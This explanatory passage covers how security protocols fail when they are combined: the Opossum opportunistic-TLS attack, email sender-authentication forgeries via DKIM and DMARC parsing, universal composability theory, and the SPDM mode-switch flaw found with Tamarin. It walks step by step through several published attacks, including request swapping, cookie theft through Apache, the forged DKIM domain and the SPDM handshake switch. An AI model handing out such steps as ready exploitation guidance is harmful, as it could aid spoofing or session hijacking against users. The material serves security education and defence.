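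Brinkmann and colleagues scanned the internet and found about 1.4 million web servers whose traffic an attacker could redirect to a different kind of service. For more than 110,000 of them, that service ran software the researchers knew how to exploit. The smaller number is the better measure of immediate danger, because redirection alone usually produces only an error.

The repair uses Application-Layer Protocol Negotiation (ALPN), an extension in which the client lists the protocols it supports. Many servers continued the connection even when they supported none of the listed protocols. Brinkmann and colleagues proposed that servers end the connection in that case, and official guidance for TLS later adopted this rule. Browsers already sent the list, so a mail server following the new rule would reject a connection from a misdirected browser.

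Canetti and colleagues had recommended making such repairs as close to the shared protocol as possible, so that programmers do not have to repeat them in every application. A check inside TLS follows that advice, but mail and file servers must also implement the check, even though their own users may gain little. As with DROWN, a website can remain exposed because of a different machine, perhaps one that another department runs.

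### Opossum: two variants with one label

ALPN can separate web traffic from mail because the two have different labels. In *Opossum Attack*, Merget, Erinola and colleagues found protocols whose two variants share a label. The attack became public in July 2025. Technology Innovation Institute's *Opossum Attack* (2025) locates the flaw in the standards themselves.

Many older internet protocols support TLS in two ways. With implicit TLS, the client begins a handshake as soon as it connects, usually on a port reserved for encrypted traffic. With opportunistic TLS, the client connects to the ordinary port, exchanges some unencrypted messages, and then asks to switch to TLS on the same connection. Web browsers use only implicit TLS, but a little-used standard, RFC 2817, also allows opportunistic TLS for HTTP, and some servers support it.

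Suppose that Alice wants a page called /cat.

1. Alice's browser connects to the server's encrypted port and sends a ClientHello. Eve holds it back.
2. Eve connects to the server's ordinary port and asks for a different page, /dog, with a header that requests a switch to TLS:

```
GET /dog HTTP/1.1
Host: server.com
Upgrade: TLS/1.0
```

3. The server agrees and waits for a handshake. Eve releases Alice's ClientHello into this connection and relays the rest of the handshake unchanged.
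4. Alice's browser asks for /cat through the encrypted channel. Eve holds this request back.
5. The server still owes an answer to Eve's request, so it sends /dog through the encrypted channel. Alice's browser takes it for /cat.

HTTP/1.1 replies have no reference number, so a browser matches them to its requests by order. If one reply is matched to the wrong request and the connection continues, every later reply can also be off by one. By causing this mismatch, an attacker can choose what the user sees without having any keys or being able to read the traffic.

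Alice's browser treats the handshake as the start of the connection, but the server has already received a request on it. Neither side can detect the mismatch, because the TLS transcript covers the handshake but not the unencrypted messages before it. As in the renegotiation attack, the server associates what Eve sent earlier with Alice's later handshake. The renegotiation repair does not help, because this connection has only one handshake.

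Merget and colleagues call their attack strictly weaker than the renegotiation attack, because Eve can insert only a complete request, not the beginning of one. She might still replace a script on a page with an older version from the same server that lacks a security fix. She could also send her own username and password in the first request, so that Alice's browser receives Eve's login cookie and Alice unknowingly works in Eve's account.

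The Apache web server allowed a worse attack because it departed from RFC 2817. Under the standard, the client sends its whole first request before the handshake, but Apache read the body of that request afterwards, from the encrypted connection. Eve could therefore declare a body of a certain length, and Apache would fill it with data from Alice's next request.

Merget and colleagues used this to steal a cookie in a test. They assumed that Alice visits a malicious page, which makes her browser submit a form to the target site. Apache reads the beginning of that submission as the body of Eve's request, then reads the text of the form as a new request. Eve wrote that text to post a comment from her own account, and she left the comment unfinished. When Alice's browser automatically requests the site's icon, Apache adds that request, including Alice's cookie, to the comment and publishes it.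 This part of the attack relies on a bug, unlike the exchange of /dog for /cat.

To see how many web servers were exposed, Merget and colleagues tried 35 ports and reached about 328 million servers. Of these, 20,121 switched to TLS on request, most of them on the port for network printing. They could extract usable domain names for 5,872 of those that switched. In 539 cases, a normal HTTPS site had a certificate that was also valid for the server offering opportunistic TLS, which the attack requires. They present this as a lower bound.

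Many more mail and file servers, over three million, supported both variants under the same name. About 1.5 million of these used IMAP and 1.1 million used POP3, two protocols for reading mail. However, Merget and colleagues demonstrated no practical attack on these protocols. In most of them, the message that arrives out of turn is a fixed greeting that Eve can hardly influence. IMAP replies also repeat a tag from the request, so they cannot be matched to the wrong request. The database PostgreSQL is not affected because the client sends the first message after the handshake in both variants, so neither side sends a message out of turn.

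Checking ALPN strictly does not stop the Opossum attack, because both variants use the same label. A new label for the opportunistic variant would work only once both clients and servers had adopted it. Merget and colleagues doubt that enough of them would, and prefer to abolish opportunistic TLS. Apache removed support for RFC 2817 after they reported the problem. Opportunistic TLS will be harder to abolish in protocols such as FTP, which has no official standard for implicit TLS. A similar confusion between modes affected SPDM, a standard that hardware components use to authenticate and attest to each other.

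### Email: components that read the same line differently

An attacker can exploit a combination of mechanisms even when they share no key or certificate, as in email. Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020), in *Composition Kills*, found 18 types of attack on the way mail systems check who sent a message. They tested these attacks on 10 email providers and 19 mail programs, and every provider and program was vulnerable to some of them.

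An email has two sender addresses. The sending server states one of them, the MAIL FROM address, when it delivers the message, and the reader rarely sees it. The other stands in the From header, which the mail program displays. A sender can write anything in either, so receiving servers rely on three mechanisms:

- SPF checks whether the owner of the MAIL FROM domain has authorised the machine that sent the message.
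- DKIM checks a signature on the message. A header names the signing domain (d) and one of its keys (s), and the receiving server looks up the public key in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names.
- DMARC compares the domain in the From header with the domains that SPF and DKIM have verified. The message passes if at least one of them matches.

DMARC is meant to supply the link that SPF and DKIM lack between the domain they authenticate and the domain in the From header. An attacker who owns attacker.com can legitimately pass both SPF and DKIM for that domain. If she then puts bank.com in the From header, DMARC should detect the mismatch.

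In one of the attacks, Eve sends a message with these fields, shown here in simplified form:

```
DKIM-Signature: d=bank.com(.attacker.com; s=key1
From: <security@bank.com>
```

The odd-looking domain contains an opening parenthesis. The receiving server handles it as follows.

1. The DKIM component looks up the public key at `key1._domainkey.bank.com(.attacker.com`. The right-hand end of a DNS name determines who controls it, so this name belongs to Eve. She has stored her own public key there, and her signature is valid.
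2. The DKIM component records the result in a new header for the DMARC component:

```
Authentication-Results: dkim=pass header.d=bank.com(.attacker.com
```

3. In mail headers, an opening parenthesis begins a comment. The DMARC component ignores everything after it and reads the verified domain as bank.com.
4. The From header also contains bank.com, so the message passes, and the mail program shows it as coming from the bank.

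Eve used only her own key. The attack works because the DMARC component treats the domain it reads as the one whose key the DKIM component checked.

Other attacks exploit differences in how the server and the mail program read a message. For example, Eve can put two From headers in a message, the first with her own address and the second with the bank's. If the server checks the first and the mail program displays the second, the reader sees an address that nobody has verified. Another group of attacks starts with a genuine message that the bank's server has signed. A DKIM signature may not cover the whole message, so Eve can sometimes add a header or text and send the message on with the signature still valid.

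Some of these are not interaction failures in the strict sense, because a component accepts a message that its specification forbids. The DKIM standard does not allow a parenthesis in a domain name, and the email standard allows only one From header. But this leniency looks harmless when engineers test each component alone. A DKIM component that accepts a domain with a parenthesis still correctly reports that the domain's owner signed the message, and the forgery succeeds only because the next component interprets that report differently.

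Receiving servers can stop the attack with the parenthesis by rejecting invalid domain names, or by passing the verified domain between components in a format that does not allow comments. They can also reject messages with more than one From header. However, some legitimate senders use old or faulty software, and a provider that suddenly rejected their mail would annoy its own customers. Many separate companies also have to make the repairs, since one may write the server software, another the spam filter and a third the mail program. The bank cannot make them for its customers, however carefully it sets up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, because the misreading happens on the recipient's side.

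## What does universal composability guarantee, and what does it assume?

Researchers found the failures in TLS and email one combination at a time. Designers would prefer to prove a mechanism secure once and then use it anywhere. Whether they can depends on the definition of "secure", because two systems that each satisfy a reasonable definition may no longer satisfy it once connected. Computer scientists first studied this problem in the 1980s, in systems without cryptography.

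### Two secure systems that leak when connected

Governments wanted computers that could hold both secret and public information. Researchers labelled every input and output "high" (secret) or "low" (public) and asked what a user who sees only the low ones could learn about the high ones. One definition, deducibility security, requires that nothing a low user sees lets her rule out any sequence of high inputs.

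Daryl McCullough studied what happens to such properties when systems are joined, in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). A later report that he co-wrote, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), gives a small example.

System A receives and sends high messages and keeps a single count of both. At some point it sends the low message "stop", then announces in another low message whether its count was odd or even. A can send any number of high messages, so either answer is compatible with any high inputs, and A is deducibility secure. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it, and it is also deducibility secure.

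An engineer connects them so that A and B send their high messages to each other, and A's "stop" goes to B. Each message between them adds one to both counts, so the counts can differ only if a high message has arrived from outside. If A outputs "odd" and B outputs "even", a low user knows that somebody has entered secret information. This leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues note that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one.

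B causes the problem because it does not control when it stops. After a high input, A can cancel the effect on its count by sending one more high message before it stops. B may receive "stop" immediately after a high input, before it can send that message. Restrictiveness, a stronger property, excludes such systems by requiring that a high input not change any part of the system's state that affects later low behaviour. Brackin and colleagues proved that connecting two restrictive systems always gives a restrictive system.

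McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, compared how several security properties fare under different kinds of connection. In a cascade, the first system's outputs feed the second. In feedback, the second system's outputs also return to the first. If both systems had one of the four properties he lists for cascades, the cascade had it too. Only two of the four survived feedback in general. The stronger of these, separability, in effect requires high-security and low-security activity to be independent. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that a related property, noninterference, survives composition without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it with feedback.

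McLean also showed that implementing a specification can destroy these properties. A specification that permits every possible behaviour reveals nothing about high inputs, but an implementation may exhibit only some of those behaviours. One that always repeats each high input as a low output one step later satisfies the specification and leaks every high input.

### A protocol and its ideal

Definitions in cryptography had a similar weakness. Early definitions of encryption, commitment and key exchange considered a protocol running alone, and researchers had to strengthen them when the protocols were used in more complicated settings. One approach was to write those settings into the definition, but the definitions kept getting longer, and each covered only the dangers researchers had thought of.

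*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) proposed universal composability (UC), a framework with a security definition that covers one run of a protocol but guarantees the protocol's security in any surroundings.

For example, Alice can commit to a value by giving Bob the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Bob cannot see the value until Alice opens the envelope, and Alice cannot change it. In a sealed-bid auction, this would prevent Bob from reading Alice's bid before making his own. But Canetti and Fischlin note in *Universally Composable Commitments* that someone who receives a commitment made with one protocol may be able to turn it into a commitment to a related value under another protocol, without learning the original value. Bob might use this to submit a bid that depends on Alice's. This can happen even if each protocol prevents such attacks among its own commitments.

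The UC definition compares two situations. The first contains the real protocol, π, and an adversary, A, who controls the network and any participants it has corrupted. The second contains an imaginary trusted party, called the ideal functionality F, whose behavior defines what a secure protocol should achieve.

1. Alice gives F her value. F records it and tells Bob only that Alice has committed to something.
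2. When Alice asks F to open the commitment, F sends Bob the recorded value.

In the ideal situation, the participants only pass their inputs to F and receive its outputs. The attacker here is called the simulator, S. It can do only what F allows, and its task is to convincingly imitate everything A would have seen and done in the real situation.

The environment, E, represents everything else, including users, other protocols and other attackers. E supplies the participants' inputs, reads their outputs and can exchange information with the attacker at any time. At the end, it outputs a one-bit guess at whether it has been interacting with π and A or with F and S.

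The protocol π UC-realizes F if

for every A there is an S such that, for every E,

|Pr[E outputs 1 with π and A] − Pr[E outputs 1 with F and S]| ≤ ε(k).

Here k is the security parameter, roughly the length of the keys. All the machines must run in time at most polynomial in k, and ε must be negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in k. The condition means that any attack on the real protocol has a counterpart against the ideal one, and nobody outside can tell which of the two is taking place. Since F permits no harmful attack, the real protocol permits none either, except with negligible probability.

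The interaction between E and the attacker makes this definition much stronger than its predecessors. One earlier definition is equivalent to a version in which E supplies inputs before the protocol begins and collects outputs after it finishes. Canetti notes that some natural protocols satisfy that definition but become insecure when as few as two runs overlap. In UC, E can carry information from one run into another while both are in progress. The simulator must respond to E immediately. Simulators in many older proofs "rewind" the attacker, returning it to an earlier state to try a different response, but a UC simulator cannot do this to E.

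Universal composability guarantees only that a protocol is as secure as its ideal functionality, F. If the analyst lets F leak something to the attacker, such as the length of a message, the protocol may leak it too. The analyst also decides what the attacker can do to a machine. Canetti's framework can represent leakage through side channels (physical traces such as timing), but only if the analyst includes it in the model.

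### The composition theorem

A larger protocol, ρ, may use F as a component, as when an auction calls the ideal commitment service once for every bid. Replacing each call to F with a run of π gives the protocol ρ^(F→π). By the composition theorem, if π UC-realizes F, then for every adversary against ρ^(F→π) there is a simulator against ρ such that no environment can tell ρ^(F→π) with the adversary from ρ with the simulator. So if ρ, using F, realizes some larger ideal G, then ρ^(F→π) also realizes G.

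An engineer can therefore prove the auction secure with ideal envelopes, prove the commitment protocol secure separately, and combine the results. The theorem also covers protocols the engineer has never heard of, because they count as part of E and the definition already requires π to withstand every E.

The proof uses a hybrid argument, a standard technique that here replaces real sessions with ideal sessions one at a time. Suppose the system runs t sessions of π. Let H₀ be the system in which all sessions are real, H₁ the system in which the first is ideal and the rest are real, and so on up to Hₜ, in which all are ideal. Suppose some environment distinguishes H₀ from Hₜ with advantage ε, meaning that its probability of outputting 1 differs by ε between the two.

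The difference between H₀ and Hₜ is the sum of t smaller differences, each between two neighbouring systems, so the average difference is at least ε/t. Neighbouring systems differ in only one session, so a new environment can test a single session by placing it at a random position and simulating all the others itself. This environment's advantage is at least ε/t.

Now suppose that nobody can distinguish one session from its ideal with an advantage greater than 2⁻⁶⁰, about one in a billion billion. For 2²⁰ sessions, roughly a million, the advantage is then at most

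2²⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰,

or about one in a trillion. With 2⁴⁰ sessions the limit would be 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. These are upper limits, and an actual attacker may do far worse. But the limit of 2⁻⁶⁰ has to hold against an environment with enough computing power to simulate the rest of the system, because the proof builds such an environment.

That step also explains two of the theorem's conditions. The new environment must simulate the other sessions, which it could not do if they shared a secret key with the session under test. Canetti therefore requires that a session's internal parts have no "side interactions" with anything outside the session. The sessions also need distinct identifiers, so that messages and outputs reach the right session.

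Second, one efficient machine must be able to simulate the whole system. Canetti gives a counterexample, which he credits to Manoj Prabhakaran and Amit Sahai, in which F does something no efficient machine can do. Each copy of F has its own secret set of numbers. If a user submits a number from that set, F outputs "success". Otherwise it outputs a number from the set of any other copy the user names. The protocol π just outputs random numbers. Nobody can efficiently find a member of a set or distinguish its members from random numbers, so a single copy of F looks like π. But a user with two copies of F can get a number in the second's set from the first and submit it to the second, which then outputs "success", something π never does.

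### Why commitment needs outside help

The UC definition is so demanding that some familiar tasks cannot meet it without additional assumptions. Canetti and Fischlin proved that no protocol between only two parties can UC-realize commitment in the "plain model", where the parties rely only on their programs and an authenticated network. The only exceptions are useless protocols, in which honest parties almost never complete a commitment and open it.

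The proof begins with a dishonest Alice who only forwards messages. The environment secretly chooses a bit b, runs the honest committer's program itself, and has Alice pass the resulting messages to Bob.

In the ideal situation, the simulator must give F a value as soon as Alice commits, because F records it then. The environment has not revealed b, so the simulator must work b out from the messages. The simulator cannot rewind the environment, and it sees only what an ordinary receiver would see.

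But if the simulator can work out b in this way, a dishonest Bob can run a copy of it on the messages that an honest Alice sends him and learn her bit before she opens the commitment. The protocol therefore either fails to hide the bit or has no simulator, and in both cases it does not realize F.

The simulator needs a power that a real receiver lacks, and a trusted setup can supply it. Canetti and Fischlin used a common reference string, a public string that a trusted process draws from a fixed distribution before the protocol starts. In one of their protocols, the string includes a public encryption key, and Alice's commitment includes an encryption of the data she will later use to open it. Nobody in the real world knows the private key, but in the ideal situation the simulator generates the string, so it can keep the private key and decrypt Alice's commitment. The string also contains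 a second trapdoor, which lets the simulator prepare a commitment for an honest party before it knows the value and later open it to either value.

Alice also encrypts her identity along with the data. Otherwise, a dishonest participant could copy her commitment and present it as his own. Several of the TLS protocols lacked this kind of binding.

Instead of relying on setup, the parties can use a group of helpers, as long as most of them are honest. In either case, part of the security argument depends on something outside the protocol. For example, if the people who generate the reference string keep the private key, they can read every commitment.

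### Shared keys and shared setup

The composition theorem requires each session of a commitment protocol to have its own reference string. Canetti and Fischlin's first protocol therefore needed a string whose length grew with the number of commitments the system would ever make. Their second protocol could reuse a short string, but they had to define a new ideal functionality that handled many commitments at once and prove that the protocol realized it.

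Real systems share much more than reference strings. A server signs thousands of handshakes with one key, and a whole industry may rely on one certificate system or one clock. Badertscher, Canetti and colleagues explain in *Universal Composition with Global Subroutines* that the basic theorem does not apply if π shares any module with the protocol that calls it, or if two sessions of π share a module. It therefore does not cover the key sharing that DROWN and the other shared-key attacks exploit.

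The joint-state theorem, from 2003, is one of two extensions that deal with sharing. It covers sessions of one protocol that share a module only with each other. For signatures, the usual method is to apply domain separation to sessions by adding a unique session identifier to everything the shared key signs, so that a signature from one session is useless in another. The theorem lets an analyst treat each session as if it had its own key, provided that no other program uses the shared key without identifiers.

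The second extension, generalized UC (2007), allows arbitrary, untrusted protocols to share the module and lets the environment use it directly. This is more realistic, but it weakens the simulator. If the environment can read the public reference string from the source, the simulator can no longer replace it with one that contains a trapdoor. A setup that suffices for commitment when it is private to one protocol may therefore be inadequate when everyone uses it.

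Generalized UC also made proofs harder, because the analyst had to study a protocol alongside others instead of alone. Badertscher and colleagues found inaccuracies in the framework. An earlier analysis of Bitcoin had used the framework's composition theorem to replace an ideal ledger with the real protocol, and they showed several problems with this step. Their solution stays within ordinary UC. They wrap one session of π together with the shared module, γ, and treat the package as a single protocol. If that package is indistinguishable from one containing the ideal and γ, then π can replace the ideal in essentially any larger system, even when all its sessions use the same γ.

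### Attested processors as shared setup

The hardware that produces attestations is also a shared setup. Many modern processors offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr, 2017) models such processors as one ideal functionality that every protocol can use.

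In this model, the owner of a processor installs a program in an isolated area and gives it inputs. The processor runs the program, keeps the program's memory secret and returns the output with a signature that covers the program and the output. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. All processors sign with the same manufacturer's key, so a signature shows that some genuine processor ran the program, but not which one.

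Pass, Shi and Tramèr showed that two parties can use this hardware to compute any function of their private inputs with UC security if both own an attested processor. If only one does, this is impossible in general without additional setup. The reason is similar to the one in the commitment proof. When a dishonest party has to enter data into a processor, the data passes through the simulator, which can read it. The simulator has no such opportunity if the dishonest party has no processor.

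Fairness requires that neither party can obtain the result and then prevent the other from getting it. This is impossible for functions in general unless the processors have trusted clocks. With such clocks, two parties can achieve fairness if both own a processor.

The impossibility results concern arbitrary joint computations, so they do not prevent an inspector without special hardware from checking a signed report. The positive results assume that the processor isolates programs as the model describes and never reveals its signing key.

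### Testing the theory on TLS renegotiation

The pizza attack, in which the server joined Eve's data to Alice's, is consistent with the composition theorem because one of the theorem's premises was false. Applications used TLS as though it realized an ideal channel F that connects one client to one server for the whole life of a connection, but TLS with renegotiation did not realize F.

An environment can show this by having Eve send the text x, Alice send the text y, and Eve splice the connections together. With real TLS, the server outputs xy as a single stream from one client. With F, a channel that carries Alice's text cannot carry any of Eve's, whatever the simulator does. The environment can therefore distinguish real TLS from F almost every time.

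An analyst could instead choose a weaker ideal, with a separate channel for each handshake, which is closer to what the early proofs about TLS covered. If TLS realizes this ideal, the theorem allows the analyst to replace both handshakes in the pizza attack with perfect channels, one from Eve and one from Alice. But the pizza site still joins the data from the two channels, and Alice still pays for Eve's pizza. The theorem guarantees only that the system is as secure as it would be with ideal components, and this system is insecure even with them.

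RFC 5746 links the handshakes in a connection, so they interact in a way that separate ideal functionalities for each handshake don't allow. An analyst using UC would have to treat the whole connection as one session, much as Giesen and colleagues did in their own model.

### Building TLS from smaller parts

Constructive cryptography, which Ueli Maurer and Renato Renner introduced in 2011, divides the work differently. It treats a protocol as a way to construct one resource from others. For example, the internet's basic protocol, IP, provides unreliable channels between machines. TCP uses these to construct a reliable channel, and a file-transfer protocol uses that channel to construct remote storage. A composition theorem guarantees that later steps can use a constructed resource wherever they require it.

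*(De-)Constructing TLS* (Kohlweiss, Maurer and colleagues, 2015) applies this method to TLS 1.2 and a draft of TLS 1.3. It starts from an insecure network, a public-key infrastructure and, for TLS 1.2, an idealized hash function. In separate steps, it constructs a shared master secret, then the session keys, and finally a channel in which only the server is authenticated. A better proof of one step can replace the old one without affecting the rest.

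TLS was hard to divide in this way. In versions up to 1.2, the last messages of the handshake are encrypted with the keys the handshake just produced. An ideal key exchange would deliver a key that looks random to everyone else. But an environment that receives the key can try it on those last messages. Only the real key decrypts them, so the environment can tell the real protocol from the ideal. The analyst therefore cannot treat the handshake as a separate component, even though this does not help anyone attack TLS.

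Kohlweiss and colleagues describe an earlier UC analysis that changed several details of TLS to avoid such problems. Other researchers later pointed out that the analysis also required session identifiers that TLS did not have. A proof about a modified protocol is hard to extend to the original, and Kohlweiss and colleagues call this nearly impossible for TLS. They kept their own analysis close to the actual protocol, but made one change to the TLS 1.3 draft. They left the server's certificate unencrypted because encrypting it made the proof circular.

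### Why engineers seldom use the framework

Cremers and colleagues write that the composition theorems in UC and similar frameworks are typically very restrictive and so seldom used in practice. The difficulties with TLS illustrate this. Engineers usually have to analyse a protocol that already exists, with shared keys and with handshakes that depend on one another. Changing the protocol to fit the theorem would mean updating every client and server.

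Proofs in the framework must also be very detailed. In the 2018 version, the analyst must separate a protocol's real instructions from those that exist only for the proof, such as an instruction to report to the environment that a machine has been corrupted. The analyst must also account for the running time each machine may use. Canetti has revised the framework several times since 2001, and he notes that many important details have changed.

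Cremers and colleagues add that the method has no support for automation. In *EasyUC*, Canetti, Stoughton and Varia produced the first UC proof with every step checked by computer. But they used EasyCrypt, a proof assistant, so a person still has to devise the argument. Tools such as Tamarin can search for attacks automatically, but they use a more abstract model of cryptography, and large protocols may still need expert guidance.

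## How did a device-attestation standard fail after each of its modes was proved secure?

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard that lets a computer check that a hardware component is genuine and runs the expected firmware, then set up an encrypted connection to it. A modern computer contains many components that run their own firmware, such as graphics chips, network cards and drives, and someone in the supply chain could replace one with a tampered copy. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (de Freitas, Simplicio et al., 2026) gives the example of an assembly-line worker who swaps a laptop's drive. SPDM is one of the most complex protocols that researchers have analysed with Tamarin.

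DMTF, an industry body whose members include AMD, Google, Huawei, Intel and Nvidia, publishes the standard. Several groups that set standards for connections inside computers, including PCI and Compute Express Link, have adopted it, as Cremers, Dax and Naska report in *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (2023).

SPDM is also used in confidential computing, in which cloud customers run their work inside TEEs. A customer can rent a confidential virtual machine, which runs entirely inside a TEE on the server's processor. Before using a GPU, the virtual machine has to check that the GPU is genuine and agree on keys with it. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024) mentions SPDM's use in Intel's TDX, a technology for confidential virtual machines, and in Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. In 2026, de Freitas and colleagues wrote that AMD, Intel, Nvidia and others were still designing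 and producing SPDM hardware.

### Three ways to open a session

In an SPDM conversation, a requester, such as a server, queries a responder, such as a GPU. They first agree on a protocol version, capabilities and algorithms. The requester can then ask for measurements, which are typically hashes of the responder's firmware or configuration, and have the responder sign them together with a fresh nonce. It can also skip this step and open an encrypted session in one of three modes.

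- In certificate mode, the two sides perform a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, and the responder signs the transcript with the key named in its certificate. The requester stays anonymous unless the responder asks it to authenticate too.
- Public-key mode works the same way, except that the manufacturer has already given each side the other's public key, so they need no certificates.
- In pre-shared-key mode, both sides already hold the same secret key. They exchange nonces, derive session keys from the secret, and each proves that it has derived them correctly. This mode suits simple devices that cannot handle public-key cryptography.

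In the first two modes, the requester opens the handshake with a `KEY_EXCHANGE` message and ends it with `FINISH`. In pre-shared-key mode, it sends `PSK_EXCHANGE` and `PSK_FINISH` instead. The responder answers each message.

All three modes derived their keys in the same way in version 1.2 of the standard. For the requester's messages, the formulas are, in simplified form:

handshake secret = HMAC(salt, s)

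handshake key = HKDF(handshake secret, "req", transcript)

finished key = HKDF(handshake key, "finished")

HMAC is a common type of message authentication code, and HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys. The salt is a fixed string of zeros. The starting secret, s, is the pre-shared key in pre-shared-key mode and the result of the Diffie–Hellman exchange in the other two modes. The handshake key encrypts the closing messages, and the requester uses the finished key to compute an authentication code over the transcript.

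That code proves different things in different modes. In pre-shared-key mode, only someone who holds the pre-shared key can compute the finished key, so a correct code identifies the requester. In certificate mode, anyone can start a Diffie–Hellman exchange and compute the resulting finished key, so a correct code shows that nobody has tampered with the messages but not who sent them. To identify the sender, the responder must also request a signature.

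### Proving the modes one at a time

Before 2023, the only public security analysis of SPDM was a three-page discussion of threats in a DMTF white paper. Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal models of the protocol, based on version 1.2.1. SPDM borrows heavily from TLS 1.3, which researchers had studied closely, but the security proofs for TLS 1.3 did not carry over. SPDM's state machine, which defines the messages a party can accept at each point, is more complex than that of TLS 1.3. It includes loops, optional steps and restarts, and one connection can carry several sessions at once.

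Cremers and colleagues made four smaller models because a complete one seemed likely to exceed what the tools could handle. One model covered attestation, and the other three each covered one key-exchange mode. They used the Tamarin prover to prove the main security properties in all four.

The researchers would have needed a composition theorem to conclude from these four proofs that the whole standard was secure. The theorems they considered did not apply, in one case because SPDM's parts share cryptographic functions such as HMAC. The proofs therefore did not rule out attacks on a device that supported more than one mode.

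### The mode switch attack

In the 2024 paper, Cremers and colleagues modeled all the modes together and found that an attacker could start a handshake in one mode and finish it in another. Suppose a device accepts both certificates and pre-shared keys and requires requesters to identify themselves. Eve, an attacker, can reach the device over the network but has no certificate and none of the device's keys.

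1. Eve completes the opening negotiation with the device and sends `KEY_EXCHANGE`, which starts a session in certificate mode.
2. The device performs its half of the Diffie–Hellman exchange, derives the handshake and finished keys, and stores them. It sends Eve its signed reply, and she derives the same keys. Up to this point, Eve has followed the protocol.
3. Eve now sends `PSK_FINISH` instead of `FINISH`. She encrypts it with the handshake key and includes an authentication code computed with the finished key.
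4. The device decrypts the message with the stored handshake key and checks the code with the stored finished key. Both work, because Eve has the same keys.
5. The device treats the requester as a holder of the pre-shared key, confirms the handshake and derives the keys for application data. Eve can derive these too.

To check the code in step 4, the device has to assemble a transcript. In an honest pre-shared-key session, the transcript contains

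```
negotiation, PSK_EXCHANGE, PSK_EXCHANGE_RSP, PSK_FINISH
```

where `PSK_EXCHANGE_RSP` is the device's reply. But in Eve's session, nobody sent the two middle messages, so the device leaves them empty:

```
negotiation, (empty), (empty), PSK_FINISH
```

Eve computes her code over the same transcript, which omits the key exchange that actually took place, so the two codes match. Transcripts had helped repair TLS by exposing differences between what the two sides had seen, but here both sides have the same incomplete transcript.

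Each mode still has the security property proved for it. Certificate mode sets up a shared key between Eve and the device without verifying who Eve is. Pre-shared-key mode identifies the requester by assuming that only a holder of the pre-shared key can know the finished key. Certificate mode makes that assumption false because it puts a key Eve knows where pre-shared-key mode reads its own.

Eve can use the attack to pose as an authorised host to a device, but she cannot use it to pass off a fake GPU as a real one, because a host still correctly checks the identity of any device it connects to.

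### Shared variables and a missing check

Cremers and colleagues identify two causes. First, the device stored the keys from every mode in the same variables, so when `PSK_FINISH` arrived, those variables already held a finished key, and nothing marked it as coming from a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Second, the device did not check which mode the session had started in. Correcting either fault would have stopped this attack. With separate variables, the device would have had no key for pre-shared-key mode, and with a mode check, it would have rejected the message.

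SPDM did have a form of domain separation. It includes the transcript when it derives keys, and the transcript differs between modes, so the modes produce different keys. A modern design would normally also add a distinct label for each mode, which SPDM does not. The separation did not stop Eve because the device never derived a key for pre-shared-key mode. It took a key made for certificate mode and used it for another purpose.

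### What it cost to find the attack

The combined model has 71 rules, each describing one step a party can take. The key exchanges account for 29 of them, attestation and related options for 16, and application data for 11. The rest cover setup, negotiation, malicious certificates and the start of new sessions. The model is about 3,800 lines long, more than twice the length of the largest 2023 model.

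The work took three to four person-months, not counting the earlier models it built on. Tamarin sometimes had difficulty loading the model and sometimes aborted mid-proof. Cremers and colleagues also had to redo the 2023 proofs, because Tamarin cannot transfer a proof from a small model to a larger one. For example, proving mutual authentication in certificate mode had taken 53 steps, while proving mutual authentication in the new model took 261.

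Cremers and colleagues found the attack while using Tamarin to try to prove that pre-shared-key mode authenticates both sides. An attempted proof also exposed the latelaunch flaw in trusted computing hardware. The discovery depended on Tamarin's interactive mode, in which a person chooses which parts of the proof to explore. When Tamarin searched for a proof of the same property automatically, it got stuck elsewhere and did not find the attack within four hours.

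Once the researchers knew what to look for, they could ask Tamarin whether a device could answer a certificate-mode opening and then accept a pre-shared-key finish in the same session, even if no honest requester had started the protocol and the attacker had compromised nobody. Tamarin then reconstructed the attack automatically. A question this narrow helps check a repair quickly, but an analyst has to suspect the attack before asking it.

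### Why another kind of model would have missed it

Finding the attack required combining the modes, but it also depended on how Cremers and colleagues described the device. A Tamarin rule states what a party must have stored and received before it can take a step. The standard let a device process `PSK_FINISH` if it had a session in progress and the message was valid, so their rule required only those two conditions and not that the session had begun with `PSK_EXCHANGE`.

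Other tools, such as ProVerif, describe each party as a process, a small program that runs from top to bottom. An analyst would naturally write the device's part in pre-shared-key mode like this:

```
receive PSK_EXCHANGE
send PSK_EXCHANGE_RSP
receive PSK_FINISH
send PSK_FINISH_RSP
```

Certificate mode would be a second process. Even if both processes ran side by side, the device could reach the third line only through the first, so Eve could not switch modes. The analyst would have unintentionally written the missing check into the model, and the tool could then have proved the security of a safer protocol than the one in the standard.

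Cremers and colleagues suggest re-examining earlier proofs for other large protocols, including those for payment cards and Bluetooth, to see whether the models omit steps that the standards allow. They do not report finding any such omissions.

### Which devices were affected?

Cremers and colleagues demonstrated the attack on *libspdm*, DMTF's reference implementation of the standard. They ran both the requester and the responder in DMTF's emulator, with certificates and pre-shared keys enabled. To create the attacker, they changed the requester's code to call the function for `PSK_FINISH` instead of the one for `FINISH`. They left the responder's code unchanged. The attacker and the responder then exchanged encrypted messages in a session that the responder treated as mutually authenticated.

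Of the implementations the researchers could obtain for testing, only two, libspdm and one written in Rust, supported pre-shared keys, and both were vulnerable. They did not attack a GPU or any other physical device, so the result does not show that any Nvidia GPU was exposed.

According to NIST's *CVE-2023-31127 Detail*, the US government's public record of the flaw, a responder was vulnerable only if it supported both kinds of session and required mutual authentication. Simple devices that use pre-shared keys without contributing their own nonce were safe because their handshake has no `PSK_FINISH` message.

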